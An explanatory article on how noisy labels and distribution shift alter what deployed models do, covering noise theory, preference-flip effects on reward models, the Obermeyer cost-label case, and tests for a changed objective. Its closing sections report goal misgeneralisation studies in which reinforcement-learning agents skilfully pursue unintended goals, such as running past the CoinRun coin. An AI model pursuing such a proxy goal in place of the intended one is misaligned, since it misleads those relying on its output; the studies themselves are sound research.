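# How noisy or mislabelled training data change learned behaviour after deployment

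## How can training data change a model that is already in use?

Machine learning makes software from examples. To build a filter for abusive messages, a programmer collects messages that people have already sorted into abusive and harmless, rather than writing out rules for telling them apart. An algorithm then searches for a rule that reproduces the sorting by adjusting numbers, called parameters, in a mathematical function. The resulting function, called a model, takes an input, such as the text of a message, and returns an output, such as whether the message is abusive. Spam filters, hospital risk scores and chatbots are all built with some version of this procedure.

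Training data usually contain some wrong labels, rewards or reference answers, which researchers call label noise. Training data also become outdated, so the data a model receives in use come to differ from the data it learned from. This difference is called distribution shift. Either problem can change what a model does after release, but it is an open question whether it changes the goals the model has learned or only how often the model is right.

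### From labelled examples to a frozen model

Suppose a discussion site wants a filter for abusive messages. Its moderators label each of 100,000 old messages "abusive" or "acceptable". The training algorithm runs a few of these messages through the model and measures how far the outputs are from the moderators' labels, a quantity called the loss. It then adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats the process with the next few messages. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of a textbook on deep learning, explains that this procedure lowers the average loss on the training examples in the hope that the average loss on all future data will also fall.

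The training procedure cannot check labels against the true answers, so it learns from wrong labels as well as right ones. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) therefore distinguishes a rule's "risk", which is how often it errs against the true answers, from its "disagreement rate", which is how often it differs from the given labels. Training can directly reduce only the disagreement rate. If a moderator marked a threat as acceptable, the algorithm adjusts the filter towards letting that threat through.

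Once the site switches the filter on, learning normally stops. A model whose parameters no longer change is called frozen, and it will treat the same message the same way on Friday as it did on Monday, even if many users complained in between. Many real systems work like this. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) observed that healthcare still relied mostly on static models that need occasional updates. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, in similar terms.

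Even when a model's parameters are frozen, the product around it may still change how it behaves. Tablan and colleagues gave a frozen model a store of written notes, to which it added a lesson after each task, and had it attempt each of 97 simulated bank-customer requests four times. When the only feedback was a right-or-wrong verdict, the success rate per attempt rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without notes. When the model also received the correct solution after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the verdicts in their experiment were always correct, so these are the gains from clean feedback.

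### Three routes from data to changed behaviour

Training data can change what the deployed filter does in three ways. New inputs may expose a flaw from training. The site may retrain the filter on newer and perhaps noisier data. Or the filter's own outputs and its users' reactions may become training data.

A flaw in a frozen model can go unnoticed for years. Suppose the moderators misread a regional dialect and marked harmless messages in it as abusive, but only one message in a thousand used the dialect. The filter learns the pattern, and its test results hardly suffer. Then the site opens in that region, the dialect makes up a fifth of the traffic, and the filter starts flagging many harmless messages even though its parameters haven't changed.

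Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff would have had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began applying the model to a much broader population, and the median rose to 136. Among patients like those in the original population, it was 22. The case is good evidence that a model's practical behaviour can change a great deal without any learning. It is weaker evidence of a hidden flaw, because when a smaller share of patients is at risk, a larger share of flags will be false even if the model discriminates as well as before.

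Retraining, which means updating a deployed model's parameters on newer data, is the usual remedy for a model that has become outdated, but it can also introduce new label noise. If a site has replaced its paid moderators with hurried volunteers since the filter was last trained, a filter retrained on the volunteers' labels will learn current slang but also reproduce their mistakes. Davis and colleagues have reservations about retraining by default, even apart from label noise, because it can discard what the old model had learned, overfit a small recent sample, and perform no better than simple recalibration, which rescales the existing model's scores.

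The remaining route is the feedback loop, in which a model's outputs affect the data it is later trained on. When the filter hides a message, no user reports it and no moderator reviews it, so the next retraining uses the filter's label in place of a human one. Diochnos notes that an earlier model's labels can be wrong more than half the time in some regions of the data, because that model may be consistently mistaken there.

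A feedback loop can make a model worse even when every record is accurate. Davis and colleagues describe what happens when a clinical warning works. The model flags a patient, doctors intervene, and the patient recovers, so the record shows a high risk score followed by no harm. A model retrained on enough of these records learns that the warning signs don't predict harm. This happens because the records show outcomes for patients who were treated, while the model is meant to predict what would happen without treatment.

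Feedback from users can change a model much faster than feedback from a hospital does. Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, describes using its users' interactions with its Composer model as a training signal and producing a new checkpoint, a saved version of the parameters, every five hours. Such a system is trained almost continuously while in use, so a user who accepts bad code without reading it may be supplying a wrong label that affects the model the same day.

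### Kinds of label noise

How much harm wrong labels do depends heavily on how the errors arose. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) sets out the standard distinctions. In *symmetric* noise, every label has the same chance of flipping, and it is equally likely to flip to any of the other classes. A moderator who accidentally clicks the wrong label on one message in fifty produces this kind of noise. In *class-conditional* noise, the chance of an error depends only on the true class. For example, moderators might miss 10% of abusive messages and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable ones, regardless of what the messages say. In *instance-dependent* noise, the chance of an error depends on the particular example, as when moderators misjudge ironic messages more often than plain insults. Islam and colleagues create this kind of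 noise deliberately, for instance by lowering the contrast of a dog photograph until the fur and snout disappear and the silhouette looks like a black cat.

The distinction between random and systematic noise matters most for the finished model's behaviour. Symmetric and class-conditional errors are *random noise* because, once the true label is known, the content of the message gives no further clue as to whether the moderator mislabelled it. A model therefore has no feature of the message from which to learn these errors, and under conditions that the mathematics of noisy labels makes precise, enough data will remove their effect. Instance-dependent errors, as in the dialect example, are *systematic noise*. They follow some property of the message that a model can also detect, so it can learn the mistake as if it were part of the task.

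### Kinds of distribution shift

Write x for a message and y for the correct verdict on it. The data that the filter meets follow a joint probability distribution, which splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, classifies shifts by which probability distribution changes. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. For example, teenagers join a site and write differently, but the correct label for any given message does not change. In *label shift*, the frequency of the labels P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same, as when an election doubles the share of abusive messages without changing how abuse is worded. In *concept shift*, or concept drift, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same words now need a different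 label.

Concept shift is especially awkward because it changes P(y | x), which is what the filter was built to estimate. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats". If the same pictures kept coming in, no amount of unlabelled data could reveal the change. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder example, "gammon", which went from a word for ham to a political insult. A moderator who once marked "what a gammon" as acceptable may have been right at the time, but the label is now wrong, so concept shift can produce label noise even when nobody has made a mistake.

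In practice the shifts occur together and are hard to separate. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most got worse at detecting hateful posts and better on the rest. GPT-4o, the best overall, fell from an F1 score of 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect that the models rely on old word associations, which is plausible, but label shift probably explains some of the decline. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, scored zero on hateful posts in every year, while its score on non-hateful posts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. If it labelled every post non-hateful, as the zeros suggest, its scores imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample to about 30%. F1 on a class tends to drop when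 the class becomes rarer, even if the model judges each post as well as before. The published scores are not enough to determine how much of the decline is due to changing language.

### Training target, learned objective and accuracy

The *training target* is the rule that would score best on the training data as labelled. With labels from the moderators who misread dialect, that rule is "flag abuse, and also flag dialect", which nobody at the site wanted. The *learned objective* is what the trained filter's choices consistently and competently favour, including on messages unlike any in its training set. (The term "objective" fits systems that act better than it fits a filter, which does not plan.) The learned objective may match the training target or miss it, for example if the filter has only learned to flag swear words. *Accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts on a particular set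 of messages. Two filters can both score 94% on the same test while one makes scattered errors in applying the right rule and the other consistently applies the rule that also flags dialect. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether an objective has changed, even if it falls or holds steady. Telling the two filters apart requires messages on which their rules give different verdicts.

### How common wrong labels are

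The best-known audit of labels dates from 2021. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used test sets, the collections of examples on which researchers score their models. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels looked doubtful given a model's predictions. Crowd workers then checked flagged examples, with five judging each one, and confirmed about half of the errors on average across the datasets. The paper estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for doodles. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 validation images, or roughly 6%. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm didn't flag.

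A fuller search found about twice as many wrong labels. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs from scratch, and the paper estimates that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The estimate also depends on who checks the labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found error rates of 11.1% and 15.7%. The two relabellings disagreed about whether the original label was right for 14% of the images, a share about as large as the error rates themselves.

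Both ImageNet audits concern images used for testing, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set. Evidence on training labels is patchier. Some papers state that 8% to 20% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. One example is *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025), which cites papers from 2017 and 2019 for the figure. The evidence is stronger for object detection, where the labels are boxes around the objects in a picture. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four standard datasets and found that the original annotators had rarely named objects wrongly but had often missed them. The share of visible objects without a box ranged from 11% to 42%. The top figure comes from the training images of KITTI, a set of street scenes, and includes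 objects in areas that the original annotation had marked to be ignored. The abuse filter has an equivalent problem if the site treats every unreported message as acceptable.

Labels for abusive language look worse than labels for photographs, though the estimates depend on which posts researchers checked. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a model disagreed with 597 of 1,922 test labels in HateXplain, a standard collection of social media posts. Two researchers reviewed those 597 labels and judged 335 to be problematic. That would be 17% of the test set, not counting any wrong labels that the model agreed with. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rejected 37 of 76 labels from the same collection, but they had picked posts on which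 the original annotators disagreed, so the 49% rate is a poor guide to the rest of the collection.

*Digital Guardians* (2025) reports that four people who knew the labelling guidelines rechecked the labels of 91 German newspaper comments. Each of them would have changed between 16 and 26 labels, but all four agreed that the label was wrong in only 5 cases. The estimated error rate is therefore 18% to 29% going by a single annotator, but about 5% if all four must reject a label. Each annotator also marked between 18 and 45 of the comments as impossible to judge properly without more context.

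The errors also don't seem to be random. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the mistakes in their datasets were mostly systematic, though they count any regular confusion between similar classes as systematic. In HateXplain, the two reviewers noticed possible patterns that were systematic in a stricter sense, such as posts with derogatory language about a group's identity being labelled "Normal". A filter can learn a pattern like that from the text.

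## When do wrong labels change what a model learns, and when do they only slow it down?

Wrong labels change what a model learns when they make a wrong answer the most common label for some kind of input. If the right answer stays the most common label for every kind of input, a model with enough data can still learn the rule it would have learned from perfect labels, and the errors only increase the amount of data it needs. The overall share of wrong labels therefore doesn't reliably predict the outcome. A filter for abusive messages can learn the right rule with 45% of its labels wrong if the errors are spread evenly, but it can learn a wrong rule from errors in fewer than one label in a thousand if they are concentrated in one kind of message.

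### What errors do to the observed labels

The same words can be a threat in one conversation and a joke in another, so let p be the probability that a message with a given wording is truly abusive. Suppose that moderators mark harmless messages abusive at rate a, and abusive messages harmless at rate b. A message can then get the label "abusive" in two ways. Either it is abusive and the moderator judges it correctly, which has probability (1 − b)p, or it is harmless and the moderator misjudges it, which has probability a(1 − p). The sum is the probability that appears in the training data:

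observed probability = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the formula for error rates that may differ between messages. It assumes that a + b is below 1. If a + b equals 1, the observed probability is a for every p, so the labels carry no information about the truth.

If a missed threat and a wrongly hidden message count equally, the filter with the fewest errors flags a message whenever p is above 0.5. A filter trained on very many of the moderators' labels instead approaches a rule that flags a message whenever the *observed* probability is above 0.5. The labelling errors are harmless in the long run if both rules flag the same messages.

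With symmetric errors they do. Setting a = b = e and subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives

observed probability − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

When e is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2e is positive, so the observed probability is above 0.5 exactly when p is. With 20% symmetric errors, a message with p = 0.7 has an observed probability of 0.62, so the filter still flags it.

One-sided errors shift the filter's effective threshold. Suppose moderators never flag harmless messages but mark 40% of abusive ones harmless. A message with a 0.7 probability of being abusive then has a 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 probability of being labelled abusive, so the filter lets it through. The filter now flags only messages whose true probability of being abusive is above about 0.83. Users would notice the difference, but the filter still gives higher scores to messages that are more likely to be abusive, and lowering its threshold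 from 0.5 to 0.3 would restore every correct decision. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a study of the same problem in physics, describes finding the threshold as the only difficulty when error rates depend only on the true class. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that a model trained on noisy labels makes the same decisions as one trained on clean labels once it has the right threshold.

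The right threshold is (1 + a − b)/2, so setting it requires knowing or estimating the error rates a and b. One way to estimate b is to take messages that are undoubtedly harmful, such as explicit death threats, and measure the share that moderators marked harmless.

No single threshold can repair labelling errors that depend on a feature of the message and change how messages rank. Suppose that moderators mark 60% of harmless messages in one dialect as abusive and make no other mistakes. A dialect message with a 10% chance of being abusive then has a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 probability of being labelled abusive. Even a dialect message that is certainly harmless has a probability of 0.6, so the best rule for these labels flags everything in the dialect. The harmless dialect message at 0.64 also now ranks above a message in standard language that has a 60% chance of being abusive. If the site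 raised its threshold to 0.8, the correct value for the dialect, it would let through a good deal of abuse in standard language.

If one message in a thousand uses the dialect, these errors affect at most 0.06% of all labels. A training set of 100,000 messages would contain only about 100 dialect messages, and a crude model might miss the pattern. A larger training set would contain more of them, so the filter would learn the mistake more reliably.

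### Errors that follow a feature but leave the rule alone

Systematic noise doesn't always change the best rule. Menon and colleagues proved that the rule stays the same even if the error rate varies from message to message, provided that for each message errors are equally likely in both directions and have a probability below one half. Suppose that moderators find the dialect hard to read and mislabel 30% of its messages, whether abusive or harmless, but only 5% of other messages. A dialect message with a 0.1 probability of being abusive then has a 0.34 probability of being labelled abusive. That is still below 0.5, so the filter correctly leaves it alone. The moderators' confusion means that the filter needs more data, but a prejudice against the dialect can change the rule because it produces errors in one direction.

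*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) shows that, for any number of classes, the best classifier stays the same if and only if the errors leave the most likely label unchanged at every input. With many classes, random errors can meet this condition even when most labels are wrong. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) calculates that if errors spread evenly over 1,000 classes, the right label remains the most likely until more than 99.9% of labels are wrong, because each wrong class receives only a small share of the errors. With two classes, the limit is 50%.

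These guarantees cover only the verdict at a threshold of 0.5, and the same errors can do harm at other thresholds. A site that wants to avoid hiding harmless messages might flag only those with p above 0.8. Menon and colleagues showed that the matching threshold on noisy labels then depends on the local error rate. In the example of the confused moderators, it is 0.77 for ordinary messages and 0.62 for the dialect. If the site used 0.77 for everyone, the filter would leave the dialect's speakers unprotected. It would never flag a dialect message, because even one that is certainly abusive has only a 0.70 probability of being labelled abusive.

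### The price in extra data

Random label errors slow learning by making good and bad rules look more alike. Diochnos presents a result that goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. If labels flip at random with probability e, a rule with true error rate R disagrees with the labels at rate e + (1 − 2e)R. At 20% flips, a filter that is wrong about 5% of messages disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong about 10% disagrees with 26%. The better filter still disagrees with fewer labels, but the gap between the two has shrunk from five percentage points to three, and a smaller gap takes more examples to detect reliably.

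Diochnos gives a theorem for a finite set of candidate rules that includes the right one. The number of examples that suffices to find a good rule grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. This factor is about 2.8 at a flip rate of 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. It grows without limit as e approaches one half, but it is finite at any lower rate, so a developer can in principle make up for the flipped labels by collecting more labels.

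In the formula for disagreement, a perfect rule has R = 0, so it disagrees with the labels at exactly the flip rate. A perfect filter would therefore score only 80% on a test set with 20% of its labels flipped. Developers can also use the formula to estimate an upper limit on the flip rate. If the flips are random and the best rule that a developer can find disagrees with 20% of a large set of labels, the flip rate can't be much above 20%.

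### Why more data sometimes cannot help

When error rates depend on both the message and its true label, the same noisy data may be consistent with opposite true labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves this. In an example based on the paper's construction, a phrase is abusive in 62.5% of its uses on one site and 37.5% on another. Moderators on the first site miss 20% of the abusive uses, and moderators on the second wrongly flag 20% of the harmless ones. Both groups therefore mark the phrase abusive half the time. Collecting more labels would not distinguish the two cases, so no algorithm could determine from the labels whether the phrase should be flagged.

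If ρ is an upper limit on a + b, the proof shows that every method that uses only noisy labels makes, in the worst case, at least ρ/16 more errors per message than the best filter. In the example ρ is 0.4, so the unavoidable excess is 2.5 percentage points. Im and Grigas also proved that ordinary training, with no correction for noise, has an excess error of at most 3ρ once the data are plentiful. They conclude that no other method can do better without further assumptions. That is true of how the error grows with ρ, but the upper limit is 48 times the lower one, and it is uninformative once ρ exceeds a third, because 3ρ is then above 100%.

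The lower limit is for the worst case, so many real patterns of error will do less harm. But it explains why the dialect problem is hard to find from the data alone. Prejudiced moderators might label 64% of certain dialect messages as abusive, but accurate moderators would do the same if 64% of those messages were abusive. To tell which has happened, someone who understands the dialect has to recheck a sample.

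### The same result for preferences

Chatbot developers often train on comparisons instead of labels. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that people choose. Let p be the probability that people would prefer answer A to answer B if they judged with care, and let e be the chance that a careless click or a distraction reverses the recorded choice. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the formula

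observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

This is the symmetric case again. If people prefer A with probability 0.8 and a quarter of the choices flip, the observed preference is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. Answer A still wins. Above e = 0.5 the order reverses. (Similar algebra applies to errors in the rewards used for reinforcement learning.)

Randomly flipping 25% of preference labels keeps the order of the scores but shrinks the distances between them. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability of preferring A depends on the difference between the two scores: p = 1/(1 + exp(−difference)). The flips lower a preference of 0.8 to 0.65, which reduces the difference from 1.39 to 0.62. Strong preferences shrink the most. If 99% of people prefer A, the difference falls from 4.60 to 1.07. A reward model trained on such data would score a dreadful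 answer not much lower than a mediocre one.

This compression matters because the next stage of training weighs the reward against a penalty for departing from the original model, so a smaller difference in reward has less effect on what the model learns. This may partly explain why flips do more damage in practice than we would expect when the order survives. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in the flip rate can lower a model's win rate, the share of comparisons that its answers win, by 30%.

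Xu and colleagues argue that flip rates in real data vary from pair to pair, and they estimate each pair's rate from features such as the length of the answers. Their length features are only the average length and the size of the difference, so the estimate doesn't depend on which answer is longer. This suits annotators who get tired by long texts, but not annotators who are impressed by them. Suppose people would prefer a short answer to a long one with probability 0.8, and annotators wrongly choose the long answer in 40% of the cases where the short one should win, but never make the opposite mistake. The observed preference for the short answer is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The long answer now appears to be preferred, although only 32% of the recorded choices are wrong, and a reward model trained on many such pairs would learn to reward length.

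### Why real networks depart from the formulas

The formulas describe the rule that best fits an unlimited supply of labels. Real training sets are finite, and most current models are neural networks with so many adjustable parameters that they can fit each wrong label individually.

In the classic demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on its training images but only 9.78% on new ones, no better than guessing. A larger network matched 95.2% of about a million random labels in ImageNet. Standard techniques for discouraging memorisation mostly failed to prevent it, although one network, AlexNet, couldn't fit the random labels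 when training penalised large parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised only part of the labels. The networks fitted the corrupted training set perfectly every time, and their errors on new images rose steadily with the noise. According to the formulas, symmetric errors at these rates should make no difference in the end, but memorisation spoils that result. Suppose a simple filter gives each new message the label of the most similar message in its training set. If 20% of those labels are wrong at random, about one verdict in five will repeat a moderator's mistake. The best rule for the same data repeats none, because it follows the majority label among similar messages. Memorised random errors are scattered, so they lower accuracy without amounting to a new rule.

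A year later, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported results that seemed to suggest the opposite. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, they added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained on 100 random labels for every clean one still classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, with five per clean one, the network's top five guesses included the right class for 70% of images.

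The two experiments' results are compatible because they added noise differently. When Zhang and colleagues raised the noise level, they replaced correct labels with wrong ones, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correct labels and added wrongly labelled examples. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones. In most of their runs, the same image also appeared many times with conflicting labels, which no network can memorise. This doesn't fully explain their results, because a smaller test on MNIST gave nearly identical ones when every noisy label belonged to a different image. They suggest that random errors pull the parameters in different directions and largely cancel out within each batch of examples, while the correct labels all pull the same way.

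Their figures also agree quite well with the theory of how much extra data wrong labels require. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Counting the random labels, the training set had to grow from 22,000 examples to 510,000, or about 23-fold. The right label's lead over any particular wrong one shrank from 1/11 to 1/51 of the labels, and an inverse-square law like the one for two classes would predict growth of about 21-fold.

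Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven noise, in which some classes were more likely than others to appear as the wrong label. The networks still learned well as long as the correct label stayed the most common by a small margin, as the exact condition requires. In all of these experiments, the errors depended at most on the true class and never on the individual image, so they were random noise in the sense used here. The experiments therefore don't show that a network would learn correctly despite the dialect errors.

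Later work found that a network can learn something useful even from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then continued training them on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped the second, because the network had already learned properties of the images themselves, and sometimes hurt it, because the later layers had become too specialised. It remains unclear why a network that could memorise its whole training set still finds rules that work on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the random-label experiment rules out one traditional explanation, that training effectively restricts the network to a simple set of rules.

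Networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual errors, a tendency that Xu and colleagues use in their training method. Stopping training early can therefore keep the rule and avoid much of the noise. A developer can use noisy held-out labels to choose when to stop, because random flips don't change which version of the model has the lowest expected disagreement with those labels. Early stopping should help little against systematic errors, because hundreds of dialect messages with the same kind of wrong label are also a shared pattern, and the network may well learn it early.

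Recent tests support this concern about the structure of the errors. Islam and colleagues generated noisy labels from degraded inputs in 90 settings and tested two methods for training on noisy data, Co-Teaching and DivideMix. Both methods treat an example as suspect when the network has trouble fitting its label. Both failed in ways that they did not at similar error rates when the noise came from simulated unreliable annotators. A method's results at 20% noise therefore help a developer little unless the developer knows what produced the noise.

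### When cost stands in for illness

The labels in a health-risk algorithm widely used in the United States had the same fault as the dialect filter's. Hospitals use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs will be offered extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that predicted each patient's future health care costs and treated high cost as a sign of high need. But sick people who have trouble getting treatment have lower bills. If the true label is "high need" and the recorded one is "high cost", some sick patients are wrongly labelled healthy, and this happens more often to Black patients, who had less access to care.

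Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the effect because a large academic hospital gave them both the algorithm's scores and the patients' medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

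To estimate how many patients the label had displaced, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used past records and measured need by counting chronic conditions, which is only a rough guide to who would benefit from the programme. Even so, the choice of measure is unlikely to explain such a large change.

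A quick look at average costs would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients in the sample cost more, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients. But they were also considerably sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and the difference in cost was smaller than their illnesses would suggest. The algorithm had learned to predict cost well, though it was trained on cost rather than health, and it also looked accurate by some measures because sicker patients generally cost more.

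By industry estimates, tools like this score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later review, cautions that the results come from one algorithm at one medical centre. Obermeyer and colleagues consider that algorithm typical of an approach many health systems have adopted. The figures may well differ elsewhere, but any tool that uses cost as its label runs the same risk wherever access to care is unequal.

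The researchers then developed a corrected version that predicted health more directly, which the review describes as much fairer and more accurate. It worked because the hospital's records contained something close to the true label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, asked what a developer can do when cost is the only label available. They trained two models to predict cost, using synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the real records. One model used 150 pieces of information about each patient, including past costs and demographics. The other used only the 128 that described current health.

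However many places the programme had, the model with less information found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it also selected more Black patients. Past costs and demographics help to predict spending, so a model that uses them reproduces the error in the label more closely. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that extra information can't make a model worse, and generally helps, when the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random noise. For labels with systematic errors, they recommend collecting the true outcome for at least a small group of patients. This sample may be too small to train a model, but it can show which information to leave out.

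## How can a changed objective be told apart from lost accuracy?

A model with a changed objective keeps its skill but applies it to the wrong goal, while a model that has only lost accuracy makes errors that serve no consistent goal. Both can get the same test score, but three further tests help to tell them apart. The direction test checks whether the model keeps its skill while its errors lean in one direction. The transfer test checks whether the change carries over to tasks unlike the training data. The intervention test checks whether editing something inside the model removes the change. Passing a test is evidence of a changed objective, though a model can pass any one of them without having one.

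### The tests applied to the message filter

Suppose the discussion site retrains its filter on labels from the moderators who misread a dialect, and its accuracy falls from 94% to 90%. For the direction test, the site sorts the new errors. They suggest a changed objective if nearly all of them are harmless dialect messages that the filter now flags, and it handles standard language as well as before. If the filter instead flags more harmless messages and misses more harmful ones across every kind of message, the errors suggest random noise or too little data.

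One-sided errors alone do not show that a filter's objective has changed, because they may only reflect a shifted threshold. A filter trained by moderators who overlook 40% of abuse will mostly err by letting abuse through, but it still ranks messages correctly, and lowering the threshold fixes it. The site has to check the ranking too. If harmless dialect messages score higher than real abuse in standard language, no single threshold will separate them.

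The transfer test needs messages on a topic that the site's training data did not cover. If the data contained nothing about cooking, the site could write 500 harmless comments about recipes, each in a dialect version and a standard version. If the filter flags 2% of the standard versions and 50% of the dialect versions, it passes the test, because it has learned something about the dialect in general. If it flags 2% of both, it fails, and its earlier errors probably came from memorised messages or phrases.

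The intervention test looks at activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. An engineer finds a pattern of activations that is stronger for dialect messages, suppresses it and runs the same messages again. If the false flags disappear and the filter still catches as much abuse, it passes. If nothing changes, or if everything gets worse, it fails. Finding the pattern isn't enough, because a filter could register the dialect without using it in the verdict. (In language models, the candidates for such editing include features that correspond to a persona.)

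One agent in a simulated 3D world has both passed and failed the direction test. The agent, a program that takes actions, was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how it learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. It lost its skill when the researchers turned its view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered capably around obstacles, but it followed the bot and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly. It kept following the bot even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving.

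### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, the agent reached it reliably.

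The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one it was trained on.

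They also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. They counted dying or getting stuck, which is a failure of skill, separately from reaching the end of the level without the coin. As a baseline, they measured how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin much less often, and larger shares helped more.

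Even the agent that had never seen a misplaced coin missed it somewhat less often than the baseline, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, suggesting it hit the coin only by luck. In their version, an agent trained with coins scattered over just the last 20% of each level could find coins anywhere.

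Adding a little variety to the training data does not always work so well. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. These agents still ran to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers trained new agents with the cheese scattered around the corner, the agents still relied on location unless the cheese was scattered over quite a large area.

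"Go to the end of the level" could mean either keep moving right or reach the wall. To find out which the CoinRun agent had learned, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so "move right" is the better description. The system also has a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The agent and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same rewards.

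Langosco and colleagues also turned the direction test into a calculation. Given an agent's path through a grid, let p₁ be the probability of that path if the agent is heading for some goal square, and p₂ its probability if the agent follows fixed reactions to whatever cell it faces. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

probability that the path is goal-directed = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

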